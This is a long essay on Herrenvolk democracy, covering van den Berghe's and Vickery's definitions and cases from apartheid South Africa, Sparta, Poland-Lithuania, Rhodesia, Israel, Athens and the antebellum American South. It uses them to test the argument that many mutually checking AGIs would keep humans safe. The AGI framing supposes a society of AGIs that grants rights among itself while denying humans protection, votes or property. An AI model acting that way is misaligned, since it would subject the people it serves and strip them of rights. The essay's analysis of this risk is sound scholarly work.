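# Herrenvolk democracy: equality confined to an in-group, and what it suggests about AGIs and humans

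## What a Herrenvolk democracy is, and why it is compared with a society of AGIs

A Herrenvolk democracy is a state in which one group governs itself democratically and rules everybody else without their consent. *Herrenvolk* is German for "master race", a word that defenders of German colonialism used in the nineteenth century. The standard examples are the American South, under slavery and then segregation, and South Africa under white rule. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and it may come to far exceed humans. A society of AGIs could resemble a Herrenvolk democracy if its members respected one another's rights without extending that respect to humans.

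According to one optimistic argument, humans will be safe if there are many AGIs and none can overpower the rest. Each AGI would then have reason to keep its agreements, leave the other AGIs' property alone and help restrain any AGI that does otherwise.

The last step does not follow, because everything before it concerns what AGIs can and cannot do to one another. Concluding that humans would be safe requires a further premise, that rights held among the powerful also extend to those who have no power. That premise is false in a Herrenvolk democracy. White South Africans voted governments in and out and took one another to court, but this did not give Africans the vote. One such regime is enough to show that the inference is invalid as it stands. It does not show that humans would fare badly, because dominant groups have sometimes extended rights to people who could not force them to, so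 we need to ask when the premise holds.

Human politics is relevant to machines partly because the argument is supposed to work for any set of agents that check one another, so human cases are fair tests of it. The comparison is even closer for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI built on the learning algorithms of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of such systems, explains the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), a conversation with a transcript on Zencastr. He says that if people worked out how the brain's algorithms operate and put them on a chip, the result could do what humans and groups of humans do. He distinguishes "controlled AGI", whose designers try to set its motives directly, from "social-instinct AGI", whose designers would copy into it something like the innate drives behind human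 friendship, guilt and pride.

Byrnes is not confident that anyone will manage either in time. In the summary of his Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he describes AGI as a new intelligent species and asks how to make sure it wants to share the planet with us. He thinks researchers will probably know how to build powerful brain-like AGI without knowing how to give it prosocial motives. If they do copy human social drives, the history of human groups shows what those drives produce when one group holds power, including a good deal of loyalty among equals and brutality toward everyone else.

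To specify what humans would need to be safe, it helps to separate three kinds of rights. Protective rights are legal immunity from killing, assault and arbitrary force. Property rights are legally secure ownership, including the power to make enforceable contracts. Political rights are the vote, the right to hold office and a part in making the law. Tourists in a foreign country have protective and property rights but no political rights, and they usually come home unharmed.

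Humans living among AGIs would need protective rights to survive. They might need property rights almost as much, since people whose labour nobody needs must live off what they own. Political rights matter more indirectly, because those who make the law can also repeal it, and people without a vote keep their other rights only as long as the voters want them to.

### The definition

The sociologist Pierre van den Berghe defined a Herrenvolk democracy in *Race and Racism* (1967) as a parliamentary regime that reserves power and the vote for the dominant group, in fact and often in law. Elsewhere in the book he called it "democratic for the master race but tyrannical for the subordinate groups". The historian Kenneth Vickery quotes both versions in his 1974 article *'Herrenvolk' Democracy and Egalitarianism in South Africa and the U.S. South*, where he takes up the concept to follow how it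 changed over time.

Van den Berghe developed the idea in *South Africa* (1965), a little before the definition appeared. He based it on the country he knew best, after living there for nearly two years. The book, whose text he left unrevised for the 1967 paperback, describes a state with a "dual character", a democracy for the Herrenvolk and a colonial regime for the rest. He also used the phrase "Herrenvolk egalitarianism" for the Afrikaner nationalists' ideal of government, which was as little central authority as possible beyond what was needed to keep Africans in the position of helots.

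His account of South Africa in the early 1960s shows what the formula meant in practice. Only whites could sit in Parliament, and only whites could elect it, except that Coloured men in the Cape (officially, men of mixed descent) still had a limited vote. Parliament passed the laws for everyone, and those laws gave officials wide powers to search, confiscate, imprison and banish. White administrators governed the rural reserves through chiefs they could dismiss at will. Only whites could own guns, apart from rare exceptions made by permit.

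Africans were denied the three kinds of right to different degrees. They had no meaningful political rights, and they could acquire land or open a business only in a few small areas. But they kept some protective rights. Van den Berghe found that a measure of fairness survived in the courts, which sometimes punished policemen for murder and brutality, though very mildly.

Vickery widened the notion beyond power. He used "Herrenvolk egalitarianism" to mean extending political, economic or social equality to everyone in the dominant group and to no one outside it. A regime can give every white man a vote and still leave most white men poor. Vickery thought this happened in the American South, where equality among whites "remained a myth", while in South Africa such equality came close to reality. By the late 1930s the South African government had nearly eliminated white poverty, largely by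 reserving jobs and decent wages for whites.

### Three tests

These definitions yield three tests, which I will label equality, subjection and closure.

A regime passes the equality test if its insiders are equal in practice and not only in rhetoric. No regime passes completely, and one can do well on votes but badly on wealth. A regime can also do worse over time. Van den Berghe reported that civil liberties had been shrinking for white South Africans too since 1948, because the government's emergency laws against African protest were mostly colour-blind in their wording and applied to anyone.

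The subjection test requires that the excluded live under the insiders' rule. The insiders' laws bind them and the insiders' police arrest them, but they have no say in either. Every state denies the vote to foreigners who live abroad. This does not make Sweden a Herrenvolk democracy with respect to Peruvians in Peru, because they do not live under Swedish rule.

Closure is the hardest criterion to apply. It requires that insiders exclude even people who meet every standard they apply to one another. In 1931, when South Africa's Parliament dropped the property qualification for white voters in the Cape and Natal, the nationalist politician D. F. Malan invoked the principle that "every white man is a civilized person who ought to have the franchise", as Vickery records. This principle made race the test, so no proof of competence could qualify an African. Van den Berghe counted 81 African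 doctors and 49 African lawyers in the country in 1959, none of whom could stand for Parliament.

### Neighbouring kinds of regime

Oligarchy is the easiest system to distinguish from Herrenvolk democracy, because in an oligarchy a few people rule and most members of their own nation are as powerless as anybody else. A Herrenvolk democracy includes the dominant group's poor among its insiders, which is much of its appeal.

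The subordinate groups in a Herrenvolk democracy have no vote and may well be the majority, whereas in a tyranny of the majority the minority votes but keeps losing. Van den Berghe estimated that the South African government ruled against the open opposition of some 90 per cent of the population. Despite its police methods, he refused to call it fascist, because it had no charismatic leader and no ambition to build a new order, and it left the white opposition and the English-language press practically undisturbed, partly because they were white.

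Ethnocracy is a broader and more contested category. Anderson, in *Ethnocracy*, defines it as rule by a particular ethnic group (*ethnos*) rather than by the people in general (*demos*). The Israeli geographer Oren Yiftachel developed the concept to describe regimes that use the state to extend one group's control over a disputed territory shared by several peoples. He distinguishes ethnocracies from Herrenvolk regimes because ethnocracies can be "open", with elections, civil rights and a free press, and can give minorities a significant share of rights.

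A single lawsuit illustrates the difference. MERIP's *Democracy or Ethnocracy* (1998) opens with the case of an Arab citizen of Israel whom the authorities had barred from leasing state land because he was not Jewish. The judge, Aharon Barak, called the case among the most strenuous of his career and urged both sides to find a personal housing solution. The man lacked an equal chance at property, but he was a citizen and could take the state to its highest court. He was much less excluded than a Black South African was in 1960.

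The sociologist Sammy Smooha calls the milder arrangement by a friendlier name. Smooha (2002), in *The model of ethnic democracy*, describes states that belong in ideology and law to one ethnic nation but still give minorities citizenship, the vote and room to fight for more. He regards ethnic democracy as a diminished form of democracy, below the Western kinds but above the line. (The political scientist Juan Linz had used the same term in 1975 for something much closer to van den Berghe's regime, which has caused some confusion.)

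Smooha's critics reply that ethnic democracy and Herrenvolk democracy differ only in tactics, because a dominant group grants votes to a minority small enough to outvote and turns to Herrenvolk methods when the minority is larger. Smooha disagrees, pointing to what minorities gain by using their rights. But his own model partly supports the critics. One of his four conditions for an ethnic democracy to emerge is a minority of manageable size, and he thinks Israel would probably have disenfranchised its Arab citizens had most Palestinians not left or been driven out in 1948. On this account, minorities get the vote partly because they are weak. That is at least mildly encouraging for humans, who might be very easy for AGIs to manage, though Smooha also requires a majority already committed to democracy.

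One country can contain both regimes. Smooha (2002), in *Types of democracy and modes of conflict management in ethnically divided societies*, judged Estonia an ethnic democracy for the few Russian-speakers who held its citizenship and a non-democracy for the many who did not. However, Estonia would not pass the closure test, because Russian-speakers could become citizens through a strict naturalisation process.

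The historian David Roediger prefers the term "herrenvolk republicanism" for the nineteenth-century United States. In *The Wages of Whiteness* (1991), he argued that white workers prized independence as a republican virtue while more and more of them depended on an employer. They secured their standing by contrasting themselves with slaves, whom they saw as completely dependent. This made Black people "anti-citizens" in their eyes, a threat to the republic by nature and not merely people excluded from it. Van den Berghe's term describes who holds power, whereas Roediger's describes why the insiders need the excluded group. If Roediger is right, the exclusion is harder to undo, because the insiders would have to give up part of their idea of themselves.

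### Sparta, Poland-Lithuania and Rhodesia

Full citizens of Sparta called themselves *homoioi*, "the equals". They went through the same training, ate in common messes and voted in one assembly, and any of them could be elected as one of the five ephors, powerful magistrates who served for a year. The helots, a subject population many times larger, farmed the citizens' land. Plutarch reports, on Aristotle's authority, that the ephors declared war on the helots every year on taking office, so that a Spartan could kill one without religious guilt. On this account, the helots lacked even the most basic protective right, the right not to be killed. The state freed some helots who had fought for it, but they did not become *homoioi*.

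Sparta fits the word "Herrenvolk" better than the word "democracy", because it meets the criteria of subjection and closure but is weaker on equality. It had two hereditary kings and a council of elders who served for life, and a citizen who could no longer pay his share of the common meals lost his citizenship. Herodotus put the number of Spartans at about 8,000 in 480 BC, and Aristotle wrote a century and a half later that it had fallen below 1,000.

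The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth took equality among nobles much further. Nobles made up perhaps six to ten per cent of the population, a very large share by European standards, and they elected their kings. From 1505 the king could make no new law without the consent of both chambers of parliament, and from the middle of the seventeenth century a single deputy could end a whole session with his veto. According to a proverb, a noble on his little farm was the equal of a provincial governor. In practice, magnates bought and directed the votes of poor nobles, but in law the holders of power have rarely checked one another so thoroughly.

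None of these checks helped the serfs. In 1518 the king stopped hearing complaints from serfs on private estates against their lords, which left each lord to judge his own case, and lords kept the power to put serfs to death until 1768. The checks may even have made things worse, because a veto that protects insiders from one another also lets any one of them block a reform. The word "Volk" fits the commonwealth poorly, because its nobles came from several peoples and kings or parliament could ennoble commoners, though they seldom did. But the commonwealth still had the structure of a Herrenvolk democracy, and race did not produce that structure. Many nobles did claim a separate ancestry, from the ancient Sarmatians, but only after the structure was in place.

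Rhodesia is the reverse case, a racial hierarchy whose voting rules for a long time did not mention race. Southern Rhodesia, a British settler colony, gave the vote to people who met tests of income, property and education, and a small number of Africans met them. For this reason the scholar Michael West contrasts the colony with South Africa and its whites-only democracy. The sociologists Chester Hunt and Lewis Walker explain the difference by saying that whites, who never made up more than about five per cent of Rhodesia's population, were too few to keep citizenship wholly to themselves.

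On paper, then, Rhodesia fails the closure test, but I doubt that its formal rules settle the question. A white legislature decided how much land Africans could hold and how many schools they got, and so how many would ever qualify. After breaking with Britain, the settlers' government discriminated more openly. The 1969 constitution put voters on separate racial rolls, with 50 seats for Europeans and the small Asian and Coloured communities, and 16 for Africans. Colleges of chiefs and councillors filled half of the African seats, and the number of African seats could increase only as Africans' share of income tax did. Any neutral standard can exclude a group if those who already meet the standard control the means of meeting it. A rule that admitted "any agent able to pass the examination" could shut out every human without mentioning humans.

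### The dispute over Israel

Scholars have argued since the 1980s over whether the term "Herrenvolk democracy" fits Israel and the territories it occupied in 1967. Meron Benvenisti, an Israeli historian and commentator, was the first to apply it. *How the Israeli Regime Is Classified?* (Ariely, 2021) sets out Benvenisti's reasons. He held that Israel and the territories were no longer separate units, because the state had built its own legal and administrative systems in the territories and settled its citizens there, and he believed this could not be reversed. Two populations lived under one system of control. Jewish settlers had full civil and political rights, while their Palestinian neighbours lived under military rule and had no citizenship. He saw traces of the same ranking inside the old borders, where Palestinian citizens had lived under a military government until 1966.

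The sociologist Baruch Kimmerling and the historian Ilan Pappé have also used the label. Others apply it only to the West Bank. Public Seminar's *Democracy in Israel Palestine Today* reports the view of Smooha's critics that nobody can evaluate Israel apart from the West Bank after half a century of occupation, with more than half a million Jewish Israelis living there. These critics also hold that the style of rule in the West Bank resembles South Africa's.

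Smooha rejects the label "Herrenvolk democracy" for Israel. He argues that Israel within its pre-1967 borders meets the minimal definition of a democracy, and that its Arab citizens vote, organise and win concessions. In his view, Israelis fight over the occupation because it contradicts the state's democratic character. He adds that if holding the West Bank and Gaza made Israel undemocratic, imperial Britain would have been undemocratic too. He also notes that Black Americans and Black South Africans fought for inclusion, whereas Palestinians in the territories were fighting for independence and did not want Israeli citizenship.

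The comparison with Britain seems to me the weakest of these. Indians under the Raj were ruled by Britain without a say in it, so by the subjection test the comparison counts against Britain. It helps Israel only for someone who already believes that a government's conduct outside its recognised borders has no bearing on what kind of regime it is. The point about independence is stronger. Closure concerns people who would qualify for membership, and there is something odd about complaining that people are excluded from membership when, as Smooha described them in 2002, they did not want it. But the point doesn't answer the charge of subjection, because military rule is no lighter for people who want their own state.

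Other scholars object to the term without defending the regime. Ariely reports that Ariella Azoulay and Adi Ophir find both "Herrenvolk democracy" and "apartheid" too limited. They see two regimes under a single government, an ethnic democracy inside the 1949 borders and an authoritarian regime in the territories. Yiftachel calls the whole system an ethnocracy. Benjamin Neuberger, by contrast, considers Israel a liberal democracy with four "stains", including the occupation, and regards all of them as matters of policy that a government could change.

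Ariely concludes that no one can settle the argument, because the answer depends on how much equality the word "democracy" requires and which borders are drawn around the regime. People on either side seldom defend their choices on these two points. Most scholars who consider only Israel proper find a democracy of some kind, but hardly any do when they consider all the territory between the Jordan and the sea. The war that began in October 2023 and Israel's deepening hold on the West Bank have intensified the dispute over borders, according to Reichman University's *A Study of the Israeli Regime*.

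Where the society's boundary is drawn would matter just as much for AGIs. An observer who counted only the AGIs as members could call their society a model republic and treat whatever happened to humans as foreign policy.

### Women, children and animals

Until the twentieth century, nearly every democracy excluded women, who lived under laws that men made and could not earn the vote by any achievement. Male suffrage therefore looks like a Herrenvolk regime in its subjection and closure, but it does not divide the population into separate peoples. Women of the dominant group shared its descent, its neighbourhoods and much of its legal protection, and raised its next generation of voters. In South Africa, these ties came to outweigh white women's exclusion. Parliament gave them the vote in 1930, and Vickery notes that this, with the end of the property test for white men a year later, further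 diluted what remained of the non-white vote. So it is better to treat the exclusion of women as a related injustice that often existed within Herrenvolk democracies, on both sides of the colour line.

Excluding children from the vote is easier to justify. They live under rules they did not make, but they gain the vote when they grow up, and every voter was once a child. The adults who make the rules also tend to love children, which a constitution cannot guarantee.

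Animals never become citizens. Vast numbers of them live and die under human law, and they are at least as subjected as any human group has been. They fall outside the definition only because of the closure test, since an ox does not meet the standards that citizens apply to one another and could not use a vote if it had one.

Humans among AGIs may be in the position of Black South Africans under apartheid, or in that of oxen. Today's humans qualify for political rights by every standard now in use, but far more capable AGIs might set a standard of competence for themselves that no human could reach, and apply it honestly. Excluding humans from the vote would then not be a Herrenvolk exclusion in the strict sense. Human societies do not, however, make protective rights depend on competence. Killing a newborn is murder, even though a newborn cannot reason, work or keep a promise. AGIs that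 protected their own least capable members but refused humans the same protection would be drawing the line by kind, as the Herrenvolk democracies did.

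## Athens: equal citizens, slaves, and the protections slaves received

Athens was a democracy for most of the period from 508 to 322 BC, and it passes the tests of equality, subjection and closure at least as well as most regimes called Herrenvolk democracies. It also had a law under which a man could face the death penalty for abusing a slave. No slave revolt forced the citizens to keep this law, so Athens seems to be a case where equals gave a protective right to people with no share in power. The strength of this example depends on why the citizens did so and how much the law helped slaves in practice.

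### Equality among citizens

Before the democracy, poor Athenians could become slaves. *The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or possibly a pupil, describes a countryside where a few men owned all the land and could sell farmers who failed to pay their rent, along with their wives and children. The lawgiver Solon banned this around 594 BC. Campa (2024), in *Democratic Eleutheria as Positive Freedom*, argues that his ban made slave and citizen different in kind, since no Athenian was a slave and none ought to become one. Later democrats defined freedom as living as one wishes, which a slave could not do. Moses Finley and Orlando Patterson trace the value placed on freedom to this contrast.

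In 508 BC the people rose against a Spartan-backed faction and set up a democracy. *Democracy's Dignity* (Ober 2012) describes ordinary men claiming the high standing that a small elite of birth and wealth had kept to itself. Any citizen could speak in the assembly and vote on war, taxes and laws. The historian Wallace cites Plato's remark that the assembly jeered at anyone who advised it on a technical matter without expertise, however rich or noble. It dragged Plato's brother Glaucon off the platform more than once before he turned twenty.

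The Athenians filled most public posts by lot, which gave every volunteer the same chance, whereas an election favours men who are already well known. The main exception was generals, whom the assembly elected. A Council of 500, drawn afresh each year, prepared the assembly's business, and nobody could serve on it more than twice. Officials had to account for their conduct at the end of their term. Juries were also drawn by lot, from a yearly pool of 6,000, and were too large to bribe easily. A public suit usually had 501 jurors and a private one 201 or 401. No judge instructed the jurors, and no higher court could overrule them.

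None of this made citizens equal in wealth, and a rich man with a few friends could still knock a poor man down. The orator Demosthenes told a jury that they seldom worried about this because they trusted the constitution. Each juror would walk home that day without wondering whether the man coming the other way was bigger or stronger. But he added that the laws are only writing, and have power when citizens come to help a man who shouts. Ober models this as an equilibrium in which each citizen helps punish a bully because he may need the same help himself, and citizens all know from published law when to act together.

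### Who stood outside

Nobody knows how many people lived under this government. A census of the late fourth century supposedly counted 21,000 Athenians, 10,000 metics (resident foreigners) and 400,000 slaves. *Population Size 2* explains that historians now generally reject the slave figure as too high, for reasons that go back to David Hume. Modern estimates of the number of slaves range from about 20,000 to well over 100,000. There were probably between 40,000 and 60,000 adult male citizens when war with Sparta broke out in 431 BC, and about 30,000 for much of the following century. Ober (2000) estimates in *Quasi-Rights* that citizens were never more than about a fifth of the population.

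Citizenship was fairly open at first. Aristotle's *Politics* reports that Cleisthenes, who designed the democracy, enrolled foreigners and former slaves. In 451/0 BC the assembly passed a motion by Pericles that restricted citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. Until then an Athenian father had been enough, and two of the city's most famous commanders, Themistocles and Cimon, had foreign mothers. *The Athenian Constitution* attributes the change to the large number of citizens. Many historians add that citizenship had become more valuable because it now brought pay for jury service and a share in the profits of an empire.

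After this law a metic's descendants could live in Athens for generations, pay its taxes and fight in its army without becoming citizens. The assembly could still grant citizenship to individuals by decree, but it rarely did. It admitted Pasion, a former slave who became the richest banker in Athens and gave the city a thousand shields. After Pericles' two legitimate sons died of plague, it also enrolled his son by a foreign woman as a citizen.

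Metics were free, but they paid a poll tax and could not own land without special permission. They also had weaker legal protection than citizens. Olbrys and Samaras (2007) point out in *Is Ancient Democracy Quasi-liberal?* that the law classed the killing of a metic only as manslaughter, never as full homicide.

### The mines and the torture of witnesses

How a slave lived depended heavily on the work they did. Some ran shops or banks, and some lived apart from their owners and paid them a share of their earnings. Conditions were far worse in the silver mines at Laurion, in the south of Attica (the territory of Athens), where slaves did nearly all the digging, by lamplight, in galleries often less than a metre high.

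According to Xenophon, the general Nicias leased a thousand enslaved men to a mining contractor for an obol each per day, about a sixth of a workman's daily wage. The contractor had to keep the number constant, so when a man died, the contractor paid for a replacement and Nicias lost nothing. Plutarch later wrote of miners dying in chains and foul air. Xenophon's main complaint was that the business was too small. He proposed that the city buy slaves until it had three for every citizen, and use the rent to support the citizens.

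Athenian courts accepted a slave's testimony only if it was given under torture. A litigant who wanted such evidence challenged his opponent to agree to the interrogation, and the two settled the questions and the owner's compensation for any damage to the slave. Orators praised the method, and Demosthenes claimed that no statement obtained this way had ever proved false. But in surviving speeches the opponent nearly always refuses the challenge, and historians disagree about how often these interrogations took place. Some think litigants issued challenges mainly so they could complain when their opponents refused.

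The rule still shows how the law regarded slaves. An old decree forbade the torture of citizens, and Demosthenes said in another speech that a slave answers for his offences with his body, while a free man can usually protect his.

### The law against hybris

In Athenian law, *hybris* was abuse that humiliates, such as a whipping or a rape, or even a single blow if the attacker meant to degrade his victim and enjoyed doing it. The law covered hybris against any child, woman or man, "whether of the free or the slaves" (Fisher's translation, *Whose Honour?*, 2025). Any Athenian with full rights could prosecute, even if he didn't know the victim. The jury set the penalty, which could be death.

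The law's mention of slaves puzzled the Athenians themselves. In the same speech in which he praised the law, Demosthenes described hybris as treating free men like slaves. On that definition, it is hard to see how anyone could commit hybris against a slave. Aeschines, Demosthenes' rival, raised the puzzle in 346/5 BC. He said the lawgiver wanted to break citizens of the habit of abuse so that they would not abuse free people, and did not care about the slaves themselves.

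Demosthenes partly agreed, saying that the lawgiver looked at the nature of the act and not at who suffered it. But he also used the law to praise the Athenians. He asked the jurors to imagine somebody reading it aloud to the foreign peoples from whom Athens bought its slaves, and said they would at once make the Athenians their official friends. He made this appeal in a case that had nothing to do with slaves (a rich enemy, Meidias, had punched him in the theatre), so his audience evidently liked to think of itself as humane.

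A third explanation comes from an opponent of the democracy. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a pamphlet of the 420s BC wrongly attributed to Xenophon, complains that nobody in Athens can hit slaves or metics, and that a slave will not step aside for you. It explains that the rule against hitting them protected the common people, who dressed no better than slaves and looked no different, so a gentleman free to hit slaves would often have hit a citizen by mistake.

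He adds an economic reason. A naval power needed slaves who earned wages and gave part of the money to their owners. A slave who had to fear every free man he met might hand over his earnings to stay out of trouble, and his owner would lose the income.

Ober built a theory on these passages. He calls the immunities that Athens gave to slaves, metics, women and children "quasi-rights", meaning legal protections from coercion that did not rest on a doctrine of human rights. In his account, citizens who set out only to protect themselves from powerful men found that a rule protecting everybody served them better than one protecting citizens alone. Their habit of defending one another's standing then extended to people outside the group. Ober does not claim that every democracy will do this, and he says that nobody can recover the motives of the man who wrote the law. But he thinks Athens shows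 that a democracy need not humiliate non-citizens to secure its citizens' dignity, even if it has no belief in human dignity.

The law's date is a problem for this account. Fisher thinks it more likely than not that Solon wrote it, some eighty years before the democracy, mainly to protect poor citizens from the rich. Slaves were probably fewer then, and Solon boasted of bringing home Athenians who had been sold abroad. If Fisher is right, democratic equality did not produce the protection. Ober can claim at most that Athenians under the democracy kept the law, enforced it among citizens and found new reasons to be proud of it.

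Events in 404 BC support this weaker claim, since non-citizens lost their security when citizens lost control over the powerful. An oligarchic junta, the Thirty, seized power with Spartan help and struck most citizens off the rolls. As Ober notes, it also withdrew legal protection from non-citizens. It killed rich metics for their property.

### What the law was worth to a slave

Olbrys and Samaras reject the idea of quasi-rights on philosophical and practical grounds. A right, they say, comes before the duties it creates, so your right to be safe is the reason I must not hit you. They imagine a king who owns all his subjects and forbids them to kill one another because each death costs him property. Every subject is safer, but none has a right to life, since the king may kill any of them when he likes. They think Athenian slaves were in this position, with the citizens collectively as king.

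The philosophical status of the rule matters when the rulers' interests change, even if it may not matter much to someone facing a beating. A protection that rests on the king's interest ends when that interest does. Mirko Canevaro holds that the law condemned the offender's arrogance without granting slaves any honour. Fisher argues that slaves must have had some claim to respect, because nobody can insult a being that has none. Plato and Aristotle both thought that masters could wrong their slaves. But Fisher calls this claim to respect very minimal, and he agrees with Canevaro that there is no reason to think the law much affected how masters behaved.

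The practical objections are stronger. The first is that a slave could not bring the case himself and needed a citizen willing to prosecute another citizen on his behalf. That citizen stood to gain little, because any fine went to the city. If he won less than a fifth of the votes, he owed 1,000 drachmas, or about three years' wages for a labourer. An owner whose slave was injured by someone else could more easily sue for damage to his property and keep the money.

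Demosthenes told the jury that Athens had put many men to death for breaking this law. Olbrys and Samaras find no known conviction for abusing a slave, and think that such a sensational verdict would have left some trace. The closest known case is that of Themistios, whom the Athenians executed for hybris against a lyre-player from Rhodes, but it is unclear whether the victim was a slave, a former slave or a free foreigner.

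In a speech of the mid-fourth century, Apollodorus accused his enemies of sending a citizen's son into his garden to pull up the roses. He said they hoped he would mistake the boy for a slave, tie him up and beat him, so that they could charge him with hybris. The story confirms that people could not tell a slave from a citizen by sight. It also implies that a man who caught a slave in his garden would beat him without a second thought, and that the danger was that the supposed slave might be a citizen.

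The case of Pittalakos suggests how easily the protection could fail, even for someone with money and connections. He was a public slave or perhaps a freedman, and two citizens tied him to a pillar and whipped him. Aeschines, who told the story to discredit one of the attackers, expected the jury to feel some sympathy for Pittalakos. Pittalakos sued, but the other attacker claimed him as his own slave and pressured him into dropping the suit.

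The law left the owner's power almost untouched. Its wording made no exception for masters, but Olbrys and Samaras think it very unlikely that anyone would have prosecuted a man for what he did to his own slave. They cite Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which a son shocks people by prosecuting his father over a death. The dead man was in fact a hired labourer who had killed a slave, which if anything strengthens their point. Antiphon wrote in a speech that a man who kills someone in his power, with nobody to avenge the victim, will purify himself out of respect for the gods, but he made no mention of a trial.

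The one other recourse for a slave with an unbearable master was to run to the shrine of Theseus and ask to be sold to someone kinder. Fisher counts this as a real but unreliable protection, and nobody knows how often it worked.

The best evidence of how Athens treated its slaves may be how many fled. According to Thucydides, more than 20,000 slaves deserted after the Spartans built a fort at Decelea, within a day's walk of Athens, in 413 BC. He adds that most were skilled workers, so the flight was not confined to men with nothing to lose. Olbrys and Samaras see no sign in this that slaves under the democracy felt better off than slaves elsewhere. They also cite historians who think Athenians worked their slaves harder than other Greeks did, because the democracy stopped the rich from exploiting poor citizens.

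### Arginusae and the decree of 403

Athens once turned large numbers of slaves into citizens, and twice came close. In 406 BC a Spartan fleet trapped the Athenian navy in the harbour of Mytilene, on Lesbos, and the city had few trained rowers left. According to Xenophon, it manned 110 ships within thirty days by putting aboard every man of military age, slave or free. This fleet, with allied ships, won the battle of the Arginusae islands, though Athens lost 25 ships and most of the men on them.

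Athens freed the slaves who had rowed. According to a fragment of the historian Hellanicus, the city also enrolled them on the same terms as the Plataeans, refugees from an allied town who had been given Athenian citizenship twenty years earlier with a few restrictions on holding office. Aristophanes confirms this in *Frogs*, staged the next winter. The chorus grumbles that a single sea battle has turned slaves into Plataeans and masters, then calls this the one sensible thing the city has done. In the same play, the ferryman of the dead refuses to carry a slave who did not fight. Historians still debate the freedmen's exact status, but the evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim by Olbrys and Samaras that the assembly never enfranchised slaves as a group.

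The second occasion ended differently. Metics and slaves had joined the small army under Thrasybulus that fought the Thirty from Piraeus and restored the democracy in 403 BC. Thrasybulus proposed citizenship for everyone who had returned with him from Piraeus, but Archinus, another democratic leader, challenged the decree in court as illegal and had it struck down. *The Athenian Constitution* counts this among Archinus's acts of good statesmanship and remarks that some of the men were plainly slaves. The speechwriter Lysias, a metic whose brother the Thirty had killed, had paid for shields and mercenaries, but he also lost his chance of citizenship.

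In the same period a politician named Phormisius proposed limiting citizenship to landowners, which would have excluded about 5,000 Athenians, but this failed too. The assembly also reinstated Pericles' law, which had lapsed during the war. The poorest citizens therefore kept their citizenship, while slaves remained excluded even if they had fought for the democracy. However, an inscription of 401/0 BC records rewards for non-citizens who had fought, including a cook, a carpenter and a muleteer. The stone is broken, and scholars disagree about how many of them became citizens and how many received only lesser privileges.

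Timing probably explains much of the difference. In 406 Athens needed the slaves to row before it could relieve its fleet, so it could not bargain. In 403 that year's slave recruits had already fought. Athens was also trying to reconcile democrats with citizens who had stayed under the Thirty, and a block of new voters who owed their citizenship to Thrasybulus would have upset the balance between the two groups.

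The pattern recurred in 338 BC, after Philip of Macedon beat the Athenians at Chaeronea. The orator Hypereides proposed freeing the slaves and enfranchising the metics to defend the city. The plan lapsed after Philip offered mild terms, and an opponent prosecuted Hypereides for making an illegal proposal. Hypereides replied that the battle, not he, had made the proposal.

### What made the protections possible

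The Athenians' own critic stressed that this protection depended on slaves and citizens looking alike. Their clothes were similar, but citizens, metics and slaves also worked side by side. The building accounts for the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, record all three doing the same work for the same pay of a drachma a day. A man who hit a stranger could not know whether he was hitting a slave or a citizen. In Sparta, by contrast, helots had to wear a dogskin cap, according to one ancient writer.

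The protections also depended on slaves being worth more to their owners when they were not afraid. This was true of slaves who earned wages, managed a business or handled cargoes, and around 350 BC Athens opened its commercial courts to litigants and witnesses of every status because this helped trade. It was also true in the navy. *Reconsidering the Status of Khôris Oikountes* (Kamen, 2011) examines a passage in which Demosthenes describes the fleet as manned by metics and by people "living apart". Some scholars think the people "living apart" were freedmen, and others think they were slaves who lived away from their masters.

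Citizens' fear of their own powerful men also gave the poor majority a reason to treat abuse as an offence against the city, whoever the victim was. Political rivals had a reason to prosecute and to bring up an enemy's cruelty to a slave, even if they cared nothing for the slave, as Aeschines did with Pittalakos.

Hardly any of these reasons for protecting slaves applied in the mines at Laurion. No gentleman was likely to mistake a citizen for a slave working underground. The miners earned no wages to hand over to their owners, and a contractor could buy replacements at the market. Athenian citizens let them die there, under the same law that covered slaves in the city.

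## The American South: equality among white men as a defence of slavery

Athenian orators mostly took slavery for granted, but politicians in the American South had to defend it. In the decades before the Civil War of 1861–65, some of the most powerful did so by saying that it made white men equal. There was some truth in this, because poor white men won the vote in the same period that laws lowered Black people's legal status further. But poor white men got much less than these politicians promised.

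### Who gained the vote and who lost it

Vickery counts only three southern states that let all adult white men vote in 1820. The rest required voters to own property or pay taxes. In Virginia, the magistrates who ran local government chose their own successors. Many southern legislatures also gave slaveholding districts extra representation at the expense of small farmers in the upcountry.

Those farmers, angry at the banks after the financial crisis of 1819, led the attack on these arrangements. By 1828 voters chose presidential electors in every southern state except South Carolina. By the mid-1830s Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas (not yet a state) let all white men vote and elected their governors. They also allotted legislative seats by white population, so a planter district gained no seats by holding more slaves. Historians call the national movement Jacksonian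 democracy, after Andrew Jackson, a planter who was president from 1829 to 1837.

Free Black men were losing the vote over much the same period. According to the historian Alexander Keyssar's tables in *State Voting Qualifications, 1776-1855*, ten of the thirteen states had a property test in 1790 and three excluded Black voters. By 1855 only three of thirty-one states had a property test, all with wide exceptions, and twenty-five excluded Black voters. New York kept its property test for Black men alone, which left five New England states where Black men could vote on the same terms as white men.

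Several states made both changes in the same year:

| State | End or easing of the property test | Exclusion of Black voters |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1850 | 1762 |
| Delaware | 1792 | 1792 |
| Maryland | 1801, 1810 | 1801, 1810 |
| New Jersey | 1807, 1844 | 1807, 1844 |
| Connecticut | 1818, 1845 | 1818 |
| New York | 1821 (white men only) | 1821 (higher property test) |
| Tennessee | 1834 | 1834 |
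| North Carolina | 1854 | 1835 |
| Massachusetts | 1821 | none |

The end of property tests closely matched the exclusion of Black voters, but either change could happen alone. Virginia excluded Black voters almost ninety years before it dropped its property test, and Massachusetts dropped its test without barring Black voters.

Bateman's *Disenfranchising Democracy* describes a purge of free Black men from the electorate in both North and South. The vote also spread among white men for reasons unconnected with slavery. Engerman and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World*, found that places with scarce labour and less inequality generally broadened the vote first. Slaveholders, though, wanted propertyless white men to have the vote so that they would help defend slavery, according to Laura Free's *Suffrage Reconstructed*, a history of the period's voting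 laws.

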